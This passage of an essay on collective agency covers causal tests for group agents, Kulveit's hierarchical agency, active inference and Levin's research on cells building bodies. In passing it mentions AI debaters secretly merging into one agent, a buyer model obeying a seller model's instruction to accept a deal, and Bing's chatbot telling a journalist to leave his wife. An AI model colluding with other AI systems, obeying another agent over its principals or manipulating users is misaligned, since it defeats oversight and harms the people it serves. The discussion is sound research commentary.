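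Treating the actor as a second agent corrects the diagram, but the method was designed for one agent at a time. If we apply it separately to the actor and the critic, we still find no incentive to influence the state. Kenton and colleagues suggested a coarser diagram with only the action, the state and the reward. One agent maximises the reward in this diagram, so the incentive is obvious, but they didn't justify using it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the one-agent model is a strong mechanized abstraction of the two-agent model, at least for a single decision with two actions and two states. In that setting, the pair does what a single reward-maximiser would do, however we change the rewards or the effects of the actions.

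*Discovering Agents* describes a similar oversight in a proposal to reward a content recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts. The aim was that the recommender would gain nothing by changing the real user's views. But if engineers build the model from past clicks, a change in how people react to content will alter the model's predictions, and therefore the recommender's policy. This connection appears in a causal diagram only when the mechanisms are included.

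### Two countries or one agent?

The actor-critic pair becomes one agent by dropping the critic from the simple model. In other groups, several members' decisions combine into one. Suppose two countries each have the utility

10*q* − *q*² − *Q*²,

where *q* is the country's own pollution and *Q* is the total. The first term is the benefit of polluting, the second is a cost that rises with the country's own pollution, and the third is the harm from everybody's pollution.

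If the countries act separately, each pollutes until another unit would bring it no gain, so 10 − 2*q* − 2*Q* = 0, or *q* = 5 − *Q*. Adding this equation for both countries gives *Q* = 10 − 2*Q*, so *Q* = 10/3. If one agent controls both countries and maximises the sum of their utilities, it also counts the harm each does to the other. The condition becomes 10 − 2*q* − 4*Q* = 0, or *q* = 5 − 2*Q*, and the total is *Q* = 2. Each country's utility is then 5, compared with about 2.8 when they act separately.

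A total of 2 doesn't show that the countries act as one agent, because two separate countries that each suffered twice as much harm, with utility 10*q* − *q*² − 2*Q*², would also produce a total of 2. Some changes in preferences don't distinguish these two cases either. If the people of country 1 come to value the benefits of pollution less, so that the 10 in their utility becomes an 8, the total falls to 1.8 in both cases.

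The test should change country 2's preferences while holding its pollution fixed. A player who best-responds has no reason to react to a change in another player's payoff if that player's policy stays the same, but a single agent that maximises the sum of their payoffs does.

| | Separate countries, harm *Q*² each | Separate countries, harm 2*Q*² each | One agent, harm *Q*² to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
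| Total pollution | 3.33 | 2 | 2 |
| Total after country 1's benefit falls from 10 to 8 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Country 1's pollution if country 2 is held at 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, after country 2's harm doubles | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last column is the only one in which country 1 cuts its pollution when country 2 becomes more vulnerable. The test takes fairly little work, since it needs one well-chosen intervention, but someone must be able to hold a country's pollution fixed while changing its preferences.

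Two altruistic countries that each cared about the other as much as itself would match the last column in every row. Whether we call them one agent or two altruists makes no practical difference in this example, but it does in others. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents with the same utility, who each choose 0 or 1. They get 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent would always choose 1 for both. The detailed model therefore has two possible outcomes and the simple model has one, so the pair is not a collective agent even though its members want the same thing.

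Kenton and colleagues found the opposite problem with their procedure for finding agents. It groups decisions by the utility they serve, so it wrongly labels a person and a robot assistant as one agent when they share a utility.

Whether the two agents count as one also depends on what we mean by rational. If each chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1 and the pair does count as one agent. Assumptions made for human players may not fit AI agents, which may be dealing with copies of themselves or may be able to inspect another agent's parameters. But an observer who is free to choose the standard of rationality afterwards can sometimes use that choice to determine whether the group counts as one agent.

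### Five countries with three voting rules

Real groups rarely match a simple model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how close they come. They simulated five countries of 99 to 412 citizens each, 1,000 in total. Each citizen's utility has the same form as in the two-country example, with their own numbers in place of the 10 and the 1s. Each country votes on its pollution. The simulation then lowers the benefit that individual citizens get from pollution, as a tax or a campaign might.

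In the simple model there are no citizens, and each country is one agent with the utility *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*². Only two ratios affect its choice, α = *A*/*B* and δ = *D*/*B*, and it pollutes

*q* = α/2 − δ*Q*.

For two of the voting rules, the researchers estimated δ for each country by changing preferences elsewhere and watching how the country responded to the total. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 changes to turn the citizens' new preferences into a value of α for each country, and tested the predictions on 500 other changes. The baseline prediction was no change. The table gives the average error, summed over the five countries.

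| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent-per-country model | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under VCG, citizens report their utility functions, and payments make honest reporting their best strategy. The country then picks the level of pollution that gives its citizens the largest total utility. That total has the same form as one citizen's utility, so a VCG country is exactly one agent, much like the groups in Harsanyi's theorem. The remaining error comes from estimation.

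Under median voting, half of the citizens want at least as much pollution as the country chooses, and half want at most that much. The country behaves roughly like the citizen in the middle. The match may not be exact, because a change in preferences or in other countries' pollution can put a different citizen in the middle.

Under random dictator, each country draws one citizen at random and follows that person's wishes. The same change in preferences can lead to very different pollution depending on the draw, so a model that predicts one level for each country will usually be far off. The model did worse than the baseline in all five countries, even though it was given the average of the citizens' own values of δ because the usual estimate would have been biased. An observer who knew whom each country had drawn could predict pollution much better, since the country would act as that citizen,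 but the country has no goal that lasts from one draw to the next.

Ngo's proposed vote on values is a random dictator rule, in which one voter drawn at random decides the outcome. A group that used it for every decision could be fair to its members but hard to predict as one agent. That would matter less if the voters moved towards a compromise, as Ngo expects, because it would then make little difference which voter was drawn.

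The low error for median voting is weaker evidence of agency than it seems, because the network can choose a new α for every country after every change. Setting α = 2(*q* + δ*Q*) makes the formula reproduce any pollution levels exactly. A country that set its pollution by a fixed formula serving no goal could therefore fit as well as one with a goal. The low error shows that pollution depends on the citizens' preferences in a way that the network can learn. The better reason to treat a median-voting country as an agent is that it follows its median citizen, who has a goal. A harder test would make each country's α depend only on its own citizens, then check whether the country reacts to its neighbours' pollution as the formula predicts.

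Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* how serious this problem can become when researchers use causal abstraction to explain neural networks. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be. In their experiments, language models with random, untrained weights perfectly matched an algorithm for a grammar task that such models can't do. Jørgensen and colleagues put almost no limits on how changes translate from members to group, and argue that the particular case should determine those limits. Anyone applying the test therefore needs to choose the translation, or at least restrict it, before seeing the results.

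### Ruling out a collective agent

For safety, it would be useful to show that a group can't be acting as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a first result of this kind, their Proposition 16. Suppose a simple model is a strong mechanized abstraction of a detailed one, and that two conditions hold:

- The parts that make up the supposed group agent have independent mechanisms, meaning that each follows the same rule whatever the other mechanisms are.
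- The translation loses no information about the inputs to the group's decision.

Then the group is not a non-trivial agent.

The proof starts with any two contexts in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, each corresponds to some change in the detailed model. The parts have fixed rules, so they respond to the same inputs in the same way after either change. The translation keeps different inputs distinct, so this remains true when described in terms of the group, and the equation for mechanized abstraction implies that it also holds in the simple model. The group therefore responds to the same inputs in the same way in every context, which a non-trivial agent doesn't do.

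A vending machine shows why the second condition is needed. Suppose it always gives tea for a silver coin and coffee for a gold one, but our summary records only that somebody paid. If customers switch from silver to gold, the machine will seem to have changed its policy from serving tea to serving coffee, although its rule is the same.

The proposition applies to a hundred programs that each follow a fixed rule, however impressive their combined output. It doesn't apply to groups whose members adapt, which may or may not be collective agents. One suggested use of the proposition is in AI debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Debate is supposed to be safe because the systems are opponents, so they must not secretly become one agent with its own goal. But useful debaters would adapt to each other and to the judge, so ruling out a collective agent would require a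 stronger proposition.

It can also be unclear what counts as adapting. Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat alone isn't an agent, because it would behave the same way if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, but that a thermostat together with its designers is one, because they would have built it differently for such a heater. A trained system whose parameters no longer change is generally not an agent, but its training process is. A language-model agent might read in its notes that the rules have changed and make a new plan. If we count the notes as an input, the agent's mechanism is fixed, and the proposition could rule out collective agency for a whole group of such agents. If we instead count the notes as part of what sets the agent's policy for the day, its mechanism has changed and the proposition doesn't apply.

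*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a closely related criticism of *Discovering Agents*, which never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent in only one version. The test from Jørgensen and colleagues also relies on mechanism variables, so it has the same weakness.

### Applying the test to AI agents

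Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their framework to groups of language-model agents that share messages, memory or an environment. They ran no experiments on such groups, and they describe the voting simulation as a proof of concept that favours simplicity over realism.

An experiment could follow the pollution example, using two coding agents that have separate tasks but share a limited amount of computing time. The experimenters fix agent B's plan, tell agent A that delays to B's task now do twice as much harm, and see whether A gives up some of its computing time. If it does, the pair may be acting as one agent. But many AI systems are trained to be helpful, so A might do the same for any agent. The experimenters would therefore also need to make the same change for an agent outside the group and check that A responds less.

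Causal tests are easier to run on software agents than on countries, because experimenters can run the same agents many times and change one instruction at a time. They still have to know which variables matter and be able to set each one separately, and their choice of variables can affect whether they find an agent. The framework also describes groups that have reached an equilibrium, but agents that learn from one another may cycle instead, and a group assembled for a single task may finish before it settles. If the events can't be rerun, as with a past attack, researchers can only use the records, perhaps with information-theoretic measures of how closely the agents' behaviour fits together.

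## What would a theory of agents made of agents have to explain?

A causal test can show that a group acts as one agent, but it doesn't describe what the group and its members do to each other. A firm may want its employees to be more loyal, and a department may compete with head office for that loyalty. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group in Prague and co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, studies hierarchical agency, the nesting of subagents in superagents. He argues in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) that nobody has good mathematics for the relationships between them.

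He compares the situation to the time before game theory, when military strategists and gamblers knew a lot about conflict and cooperation but few people thought mathematics could help. His group, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, announced in 2022 that it was looking for a "vertical game theory", because existing game theory mostly covers agents on one level, such as two people or two countries.

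### What the theory must do

Kulveit wants a theory that meets these requirements:

- Agents at every level are the same type of mathematical object, so a superagent can itself be part of a larger agent.
- The objects represent beliefs and goals as well as actions.
- The theory can describe real situations. These include conflict between layers, layers with different beliefs, a superagent that gains agency at its members' expense, and goals that one layer has about another.

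Ordinary game theory assumes that players choose separately. Adding a firm as an extra player alongside its employees would break this assumption, because the firm acts only through them, so each of its moves would also be an employee's move.

Social choice theory, the field of Arrow's theorem, connects the layers only upwards, from members to the group. Members vote, and the result is usually a decision or a contract rather than an agent. In Daniel Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit says that such a theory can't easily express what it means for a corporation to want more loyal employees. Models of markets connect the layers in both directions, because traders move prices and prices change what traders do. But the traders in these models interact only through bids, whereas people also advise one another and make private deals.

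The formula for combining agents by multiplying their probabilities meets the first requirement, because the result is another set of probabilities and so the same type of object as its members. But the formula doesn't describe how the combined agent might try to change its members.

### Influence in both directions

Suppose Ana, a cautious engineer, joins a firm that launches products quickly. She influences the firm's aims by arguing in meetings and choosing what to work on. The firm also influences her, as she learns what her colleagues consider normal. *A Variational Approach to Scripts* describes a social group as people who share expectations about acceptable behaviour, so learning those expectations is part of joining the group. If the firm then promotes her to a job with a sales target, she will spend her days thinking about sales.

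Selection can change a firm's workforce even if no employee changes their mind. Suppose half of the staff like fast launches and half don't. Each year 10% of the first group and 30% of the second leave, and the firm fills the vacancies with equal numbers of each. The share who like fast launches rises to 72% after ten years, then approaches 75%. If the staff have a say in the firm's plans, the firm will want fast launches even more.

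This is a problem for any theory that takes the members' preferences as given. In the earlier example of the firm with sales and safety teams, delaying the product gave the largest total utility, 12. If the firm replaces the safety team with people who like an immediate launch as much as the sales team does, launching gives a total of 20. This result scores higher on Harsanyi's formula, although the product is no safer and the firm has only changed whose wishes it adds up.

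A theory of hierarchical agency should be able to tell a cult from a family that works well. In Kulveit's example, cult members seem to have lost some of their agency to the group, even though they approve of what they are doing and share the cult's goals. In the family, belonging to the group makes each member more capable. Comparing goals wouldn't reveal the problem in the cult, so telling the two apart requires some measure of how much agency each layer has, which Kulveit doesn't have yet.

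He links this to how values change over time, because he thinks a single mind can also have parts with different desires. He wants, for example, to reduce the risks from AI, drink good tea and spend time with his partner. One part could suppress the others, or the parts could reach an arrangement that serves them all, and the person's later values depend on which happens.

AI systems that learn conflicting goals face the same problem. In Kulveit's example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, told a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. The journalist may have wanted a sensational interview, and he got one, so this may not have been a simple failure of alignment. If developers give a system conflicting instructions without saying how to combine them, almost anything it does will follow some of them. Kulveit wants a theory that defines which ways of resolving such conflicts are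 fair, and what it would mean for a superagent to be kind to its parts.

### Active inference

Kulveit thinks active inference is the most promising place to start, because it describes beliefs, goals and actions in the same terms. Karl Friston and others developed the theory in neuroscience. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can revise its beliefs or move the body to make the prediction come true. For example, someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea, and isn't, can reach for the cup.

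An agent that only wanted accurate predictions would look for a predictable environment. To give it preferences, the theory adds expectations that experience can't revise. A person "expects" a normal body temperature, and when they get cold they put on a coat instead of learning to expect a lower one. In this theory, a firm that wants loyal employees has a fixed expectation of loyalty and acts to bring it about.

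The theory measures how badly an observation *o* fits an agent's expectations by its surprise, −ln *p*(*o*), where *p*(*o*) is the probability the agent gave it. Suppose an agent has a fixed expectation of winning 90% of the time. A win then has a surprise of 0.11 and a loss 2.30. If one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, the average surprise is 0.54 on the first and 1.86 on the second, so the agent plays the first to keep its average surprise low. In a more familiar theory, the agent would play the first because it wants to win.

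Surprise is often hard to calculate, so agents in the theory minimise a quantity that is never smaller, called free energy. Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, write it as

*F* = *D*[*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s* | *o*)] − ln *p*(*o*).

Here *s* is the hidden state of the world, *q*(*s*) is the agent's belief about it, and *D* measures how far that belief is from the best one given the observation. Better perception reduces the first term, and action can reduce the second by changing what the agent observes. When agents plan, they also take into account how much they expect to learn.

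Filan objected that beliefs should change to fit the world, whereas desires should change the world to fit them. A person who predicts seeing their hand around a cup could satisfy the prediction by looking at a photograph. Kulveit answered that a photograph wouldn't fit the rest of what the person knows. But good illusions fool people, and he thinks wishful thinking may be so common because beliefs and wishes blur together. He considers the theory unfinished and thinks some of its larger claims may be too ambitious.

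Those claims rely on Markov blankets. The Markov blanket of a set of variables is a second set that, once known, makes all other variables irrelevant to predicting the first. In work on active inference, the blanket is the agent's boundary, made up of sensory states, through which the world affects the agent, and active states, through which the agent affects the world. According to Friston's free energy principle, any system that maintains such a boundary can be described as minimising free energy. If cells, people and societies all have blankets, then agents are nested inside agents at every scale, and the theory describes them all in the same way.

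### Deriving a group's model from its members

Waade and colleagues tested how a group's model relates to its members' models. They built groups of 4, 8, 16 or 100 simulated agents that chose repeatedly among three slot machines, which paid out 80%, 20% and 20% of the time. One extra program passed each result to the members, and another turned their votes into the group's choice. These two programs formed the group's Markov blanket, which the researchers put in place by hand.

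The researchers then fitted an active inference model to each group's behaviour, treating the group as one agent. They estimated a number, α, which measures how reliably an agent picks what it considers the best option. When α is 0, the agent chooses at random.

| Members | How the group chose | Estimated α of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | In proportion to the votes | The same as each member's |
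| Different α | In proportion to the votes | Near the members' average, but rising more slowly |
| Different α | The option with most votes | Much higher, especially in large groups |
| Different preferences | In proportion to the votes | Much lower |

A group that chooses each option with probability proportional to its votes is in effect following a randomly chosen member, so a group of identical members behaves like one of them. Taking the option with the most votes instead cancels out individual errors. If each of 100 members picks the best machine 60% of the time and splits its other picks evenly among the remaining machines, the best machine will almost always win.

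The result for different preferences shows how a model of a group can mislead. Suppose half of the members are determined to win and half are determined to lose. The group will play the best machine half of the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. From outside, this looks like one agent that wants to win but often makes mistakes, although the group is really two factions with opposite goals and neither makes mistakes. Waade and colleagues acknowledge that different models can produce the same behaviour, in which case observing the group can't distinguish them. Removing one faction would show which of these two models is right.

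Their method fits a model to what the group does. Heins, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Spin glass systems as collective active inference*, instead derived the group's model mathematically from those of its members. Each agent in their system is either "up" or "down". It looks at its neighbours, infers which state is typical, and then chooses its own state at random according to that belief. The probability that it chooses "up" is

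1 / (1 + exp(−2(ζ + γΔ))),

where Δ is the number of neighbours that are up minus the number that are down, γ is how much the agent trusts them, and ζ is its initial bias. With no bias, a trust of 0.5, three neighbours up and one down, the probability is 88%.

Heins and colleagues proved that such a group carries out a form of Bayesian inference. If experimenters hold some agents fixed to represent data, how often the others end up in each pattern matches that pattern's probability given the data. The result holds only if the two agents in every neighbouring pair trust each other equally and agents update one at a time. For example, if two agents always copy each other and start with one up and one down, they agree after one move when they take turns, but swap states forever when they move at the same time.

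Even when the result holds, the group makes inferences but doesn't act to bring about what it prefers. Active inference by the members therefore doesn't guarantee active inference by the group, which is why Heins and colleagues reject the claim that systems are active inference agents "all the way down".

A group may also appear to make inferences that its members don't. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (Heins, 2026) simulates schools of fish that prefer dark water. Each fish slows down in darker water and otherwise follows simple rules about its neighbours. No fish estimates where the shade is, but the school tends to find it. Heins built a model that treats differences in speed as evidence. If the fish on the left are slower than those on the right, the water on the left is probably darker.

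With 64 fish, the model's estimate for the whole school was accurate to within about 14 degrees of the true direction. With 256, it was off by about 57 degrees, partly because a large school covers water where the shade lies in different directions. The model also became overconfident as schools grew, and with 128 fish its squared errors were about three times what its stated uncertainty implied. When Heins shuffled the speeds of nearby fish, the estimates became almost useless, so they did depend on which fish were slow.

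That shows that the school's movements contain the information, but not that the school uses it. A meteorologist can work out the wind's direction from a field of wheat, even though the wheat makes no inference. Heins proposes that the school carries out roughly the model's calculation as it turns, and tests this by comparing the model's predictions with where the school goes next.

### Do Markov blankets mark real agents?

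Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022) that researchers have confused a property of their models with a property of the world. Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a tool for reasoning about probabilities. Bruineberg and colleagues adapt one of his examples, in which a cat or a burglar causes movement in a house, and movement or a power surge sets off an alarm. Neighbours who hear the alarm may phone the owner. An owner who already knows about the cat, the burglar, the alarm and the power surge learns nothing more from the phone calls about whether anything moved. Those four things make up the Markov blanket of the movement, but they are not the boundary of anything.

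Friston and others use blankets to mark physical boundaries, such as the edge of a cell. Bruineberg and colleagues compare this to mistaking the contour lines on a map for features of the landscape. They examine an influential simulation by Friston in which particles in a "primordial soup" appear to form a cell with a membrane. Friston selects the eight most closely connected particles as the inside and calculates their blanket, which surrounds them because the forces act only over short distances. He also leaves some of the simulation's forces out of the analysis, and a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would give a very different network.

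Bruineberg and colleagues accept blankets as a statistical tool, but argue that using one to show where an agent ends requires further philosophical premises, which the mathematics doesn't supply. Some of the published replies go further. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that blankets can't do what supporters of the free energy principle want even if we accept them as boundaries, and *There is no “inference within a model”* argues that they are the wrong tool for deciding whether a mind extends beyond the body. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, are more sympathetic. They think a sharp distinction between useful descriptions and real boundaries hides a continuum.

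A related criticism is that a boundary isn't enough for agency. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) reports an analysis by Baltieri and Suzuki that tested several theories against three conditions: an agent must be a distinct individual, it must take an active part in its interactions with the world, and it must have norms by which it can succeed or fail. They found that the free energy principle doesn't meet all three.

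People can still use active inference to predict a group, which is all that Dennett's test requires. But the theory can't identify superagents automatically. Someone who models a firm has to decide whether its contractors are inside the boundary, and that decision may determine whether the firm looks like an agent.

### Objections to the hierarchical approach

A commenter on Kulveit's post asked if the key question was still whether the agents at the top of the hierarchy are aligned. Kulveit replied that the upper layer needn't be the more powerful one. A university's Tea Appreciation Society is a weak superagent made up of students, and it is "upper" only in the sense that it contains them. A chief executive is at the top of a firm's organisation chart but is still a subagent of the firm, and so is a program that assigns tasks to other programs. Aligning that program would help but might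 not be enough, since the boards in Critch's production web had sensible aims and still gave up control.

A commenter on the group's 2022 announcement raised the more basic objection that getting one AI system to do what its developers intend is much harder and more dangerous than any other alignment problem, and has little in common with the rest. If that is right, a theory of superagents can wait until somebody has solved the harder problem. Kulveit's group instead expects the problems to affect one another. For instance, an AI system that is good at persuading people could change politics even if it does what its developers want.

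Another critic argued that a human mind has parts but that treating them as agents isn't very useful, and expected the same of the first AI systems with general abilities. This objection doesn't weaken the case for applying the framework to firms and states, whose parts are people. Another warned against assuming that the same rules apply at every level, since large systems often behave in ways that their parts don't. This directly challenges Kulveit's first requirement. The fragile result from Heins and colleagues gives the warning some support.

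A reviewer of the post was unsure whether the hierarchical frame mattered, but agreed that researchers should work out when a system of agents counts as one agent. The reviewer suggested a toy model in which two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. If both toss coins, each player still counts as an agent, because each may have a good reason to toss, such as being unpredictable to the other. But the pair doesn't count as one agent, because a single agent controlling both choices would have no need to be unpredictable to itself and could always do at least as well by choosing the best pair of results directly.

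Another complaint was that alignment researchers rely too much on mathematics, when people usually understand complex systems by combining many partial tools. Kulveit answered that developers now train AI systems with ordinary words such as "honesty". He thinks this works because the training is fairly light, and that much heavier training could make a system's understanding of the word drift from what people mean by it. An equation for how values should change would be more stable, though someone would first have to find the right one.

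Kulveit told Filan in 2024 that his group was still trying to invent the theory, an effort he described as a moonshot. The group's more immediate results concern language models. In *Predictive Minds*, a 2023 paper, Kulveit and his co-authors compared language models with active inference agents and found that the models lack a fast loop between acting and learning from the results. They predicted that models would become more like agents, and more aware of their own situation, as that loop closed. The group has also built software called InterLab for experiments in which language models negotiate, for example over a car sale. A buyer's model trained to be helpful might obey when the seller's model tells it to accept the deal.

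## What does the growth of bodies from cells suggest about collective agents?

Nobody has a finished theory of agents made of agents, but biologists can already experiment on a possible example. An animal's body grows from one cell into a huge number of cells, each of which takes in food, responds to signals and regulates its own chemistry. These cells build the shape of the body and its organs in a process called morphogenesis. No cell has a plan of the whole body, yet frog eggs reliably become frogs. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, argues that the cells together form a collective agent whose goal is a particular anatomy.

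Levin's test for whether a system is pursuing a goal is to disturb it and see whether it reaches the same end by another route. In Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, he replies to people who call morphogenesis mere complexity that growing bodies take new steps to reach the same result when something gets in the way. An early human embryo that splits in two, for example, produces twins and not two half-bodies. A complicated result isn't enough to show that a system has a goal. A line of falling dominoes can draw an elaborate picture, but if somebody takes out a few dominoes, the ones after the gap stay standing.

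### The same anatomy by another route

*Bioelectric networks* describes how the thin tubes in a newt's kidneys form when its cells are much larger than normal. Fewer cells go into each tube, and the tube stays the same size. Cells normally cooperate with their neighbours to make the tube, but when they are huge, a single cell bends around on itself to make it. The newt gets the same anatomy from a different mechanism. This is good evidence that something controls the size of the tube as well as the behaviour of each cell, though it doesn't show what.

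Tadpoles provide a harder test, because their faces have to change a great deal to become frog faces. If every organ moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction, an eye that started in the wrong place would finish in the wrong place. In *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012) gave tadpoles misshapen faces by interfering with a protein that pumps hydrogen ions across cell membranes, then measured how the shapes changed with age. Some of the defects corrected themselves. According to *Bioelectric networks*, displaced organs travel along new paths, as far as necessary, to form a largely normal frog face.

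Other defects stay as they are. *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* adds that earlier research had left it unclear how the animals detect a defect. The uncorrected defects don't refute Levin, because agents can fail. But the claim that the cells are aiming at a normal face would be more convincing if it predicted which defects they will correct.

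### Flatworms with two heads

Levin's best-known experiment tries to change the supposed goal itself, whereas the experiments with tadpoles and newts change only the starting point or the materials. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut the heads and tails off planarian flatworms, which can regrow a whole body from a fragment, and kept the middle pieces in octanol for about three days. Octanol blocks gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells pass electrical signals. Three weeks after the cut, 72% of nearly 600 pieces had become normal-looking worms, 25% had a head at each end, and the few others had no eyes.

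Tufts Now's *Researchers reveal bioelectric patterns guiding worms' regenerative body plan after injury* (2017) reports that the researchers at first assumed the treatment hadn't affected the normal-looking worms, but then cut those worms again.

| Worms | Treatment after cutting | Pieces | Grew two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Octanol | Nearly 600 | 25% |
| One-headed, treated before | Plain water | 155 | 23% |
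| One-headed, treated before | Octanol again | 439 | 24.5% |
| Two-headed | Plain water | 100 | 100% |
| One-headed, treated before | A drug that changes cell voltage | 100 | 1% |

Pieces of this size from untreated worms don't grow two heads in plain water. The worms were clones, and octanol leaves their tissues within a day, so neither genetic differences nor leftover octanol explains the second row. Even neighbouring pieces of the same worm could grow different numbers of heads. In effect, each piece has an independent 75% chance of growing a single head. Two-headed worms never revert on their own, so after four rounds of cutting, counting the first, about 32% of lineages (0.75⁴) would still have one head.

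Durant and colleagues then looked for what stored the hidden change. The one-headed worms had normal tails, normal activity in the head and tail genes that the researchers checked, and a normal distribution of dividing stem cells. They differed from ordinary worms in the voltage across their cells' membranes. This voltage is weaker in an ordinary worm's head than in its tail, but in treated worms that later grew a second head, the tail's voltage resembled a head's. When the researchers cut 102 two-headed worms and gave them a drug that strengthens the voltage, 34% grew back with one head and stayed one-headed through at least four more rounds of cutting. All 102 worms in the comparison group stayed two-headed.

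The review *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* notes that the same drug can leave ordinary worms with no head at all. The drug may therefore have suppressed the second head, but suppression alone wouldn't explain why the change outlasted the drug. The evidence that voltage stores the pattern has two weaker points. The dye that reveals voltage shows only the outermost few layers of cells, and the measurements focused on worms that went on to grow two heads, so they leave open whether the worms that stayed one-headed looked any different.

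Changing the voltage isn't the only way to produce a second head. *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel*, a critique of a related paper from Levin's lab, points out that other researchers produced two-headed worms by blocking β-catenin, a protein that may work as a molecular switch between head and tail. It also cites a report of four two-headed worms in a single untreated culture of another species. Flatworm cells can evidently already build a second head, and octanol may have flipped an existing switch. Durant and colleagues reply that the existing molecular models don't explain why the change lasts for generations or why only some pieces show it.

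In another species, octanol changed the kind of head that grew instead of the number. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that worms with unaltered genes grew heads and brains shaped like those of three other species. Weeks later, their heads began returning to their own species' shape, so this change, unlike the two-headed one, was temporary.

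### How cells might share information and stress

Levin's explanation begins with the voltage that all cells, not just nerve cells, have across their membranes. Gap junctions let a change in one cell's voltage spread to its neighbours, and a connected group can keep a pattern of voltages stable for a long time. Levin compares this to memory in a brain or a computer. In tadpoles, a voltage pattern marks where parts of the face will form.

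Such connections also make it harder to separate one cell's experience from another's. A cell can normally tell whether a signal came from outside or began within it. 3:16 AM's *Biology 1*, an essay on the politics of this research, explains that an electrical change passing through a gap junction carries no sign of where it began, so the neighbour responds as though the original event had happened to it. The resulting record is correct about what happened to the pair, though not about the neighbour's own past.

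Cells may share stress as well as information. *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* (2026) describes a simulation by Shreesha and Levin in which cells on a grid had to arrange themselves into a target picture. When stress stayed within each cell, misplaced cells got stuck behind neighbours that were already in the right place and so didn't move. When stress could leak from one cell to the next, the neighbours shifted and let them through. Each cell was still only reducing its own stress, some of which now came from other cells, so this cooperation didn't require altruism. The programmers supplied the target picture, so the simulation shows how cells could reach a shared goal but not how they would come to have one.

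### Cognitive light cones and cancer

Levin uses the term "cognitive light cone" for the outer limit, in space and time, of the largest goal a system can pursue. A volcano can cool the whole planet for a year, but it has no cognitive light cone because it isn't pursuing a goal. A single cell may keep its own acidity steady from minute to minute, while the cells in the stump of a salamander's leg together rebuild the leg over weeks. On this account, a selfish cell that joins the network becomes part of a larger system with larger goals, rather than becoming generous itself.

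The idea is vivid, but a cone's size is hard to measure. If one system pursues a goal across a city for an hour and another tends a garden for ten years, it isn't clear which has the larger cone. Distance is an even poorer measure for software, because a program can delete a file in another country as easily as one in the next room. For AI agents, it might be better to measure how many machines and people a goal involves and how long the agents keep pursuing it after interruptions.

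Levin explains cancer as a shrinking light cone. Cells that drop out of the body's shared signalling return to goals on the scale of a single cell and treat the rest of the body as surroundings to exploit. The more usual explanation starts with mutations that let cells multiply when they shouldn't. Both could be true, since a mutation might disconnect the cell. But if the lost connection is the main problem, restoring normal signalling should make some cancer cells behave normally again, even though they still carry the mutation.

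In *From Cancer to AI Alignment*, Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin (2026) extend this to harm that AI systems and people do to each other as a side effect of pursuing their own goals. They define such harm in terms of light cones, and suggest that market mechanisms could let AI systems and people shape each other's goals until those goals are compatible. But a large light cone doesn't guarantee safety. A swarm that works for a month across a thousand machines has a larger light cone than a chatbot answering a question, and it can do far more damage if its goal is bad.

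The comparison with cancer also favors the body over its cells. 3:16 AM objects that a body is indifferent to its individual cells, and that authoritarian governments already describe dissenters as a disease. The objection matters for AI too, because an agent that leaves a harmful swarm to warn its operators would count as a cancer of the swarm, even though it is doing what the operators would want.

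### How groups become individuals

*The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, describes a series of changes in which things that had reproduced separately came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into animals and plants, and solitary insects into colonies. Biologists call these changes evolutionary transitions in individuality. The usual obstacle is that a member can gain by cheating. A cell that divides faster than its neighbours leaves more descendants within the body, even if it harms the body. A group becomes more like an individual as something suppresses this competition, so that its members can do well only if the group does.

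Most animals begin as a single cell, which helps suppress cheating among their cells. Suppose half of the cells in a simple animal are cheats, which double eleven times while the others double ten times. Cheats then make up two-thirds of the body. If the animal reproduces by shedding large random clumps of cells, all its young start with about two-thirds cheats, and that share grows with each generation. If it reproduces through single cells, two-thirds of its young consist entirely of cheats and one-third contain none. If the bodies made of cheats don't work, they die, and so do the cheats in them.

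Early in life, many animals set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm, so a skin cell that multiplies leaves no descendants in the animal's offspring. Honeybee workers eat eggs that other workers lay, which leaves most of the reproduction to the queen.

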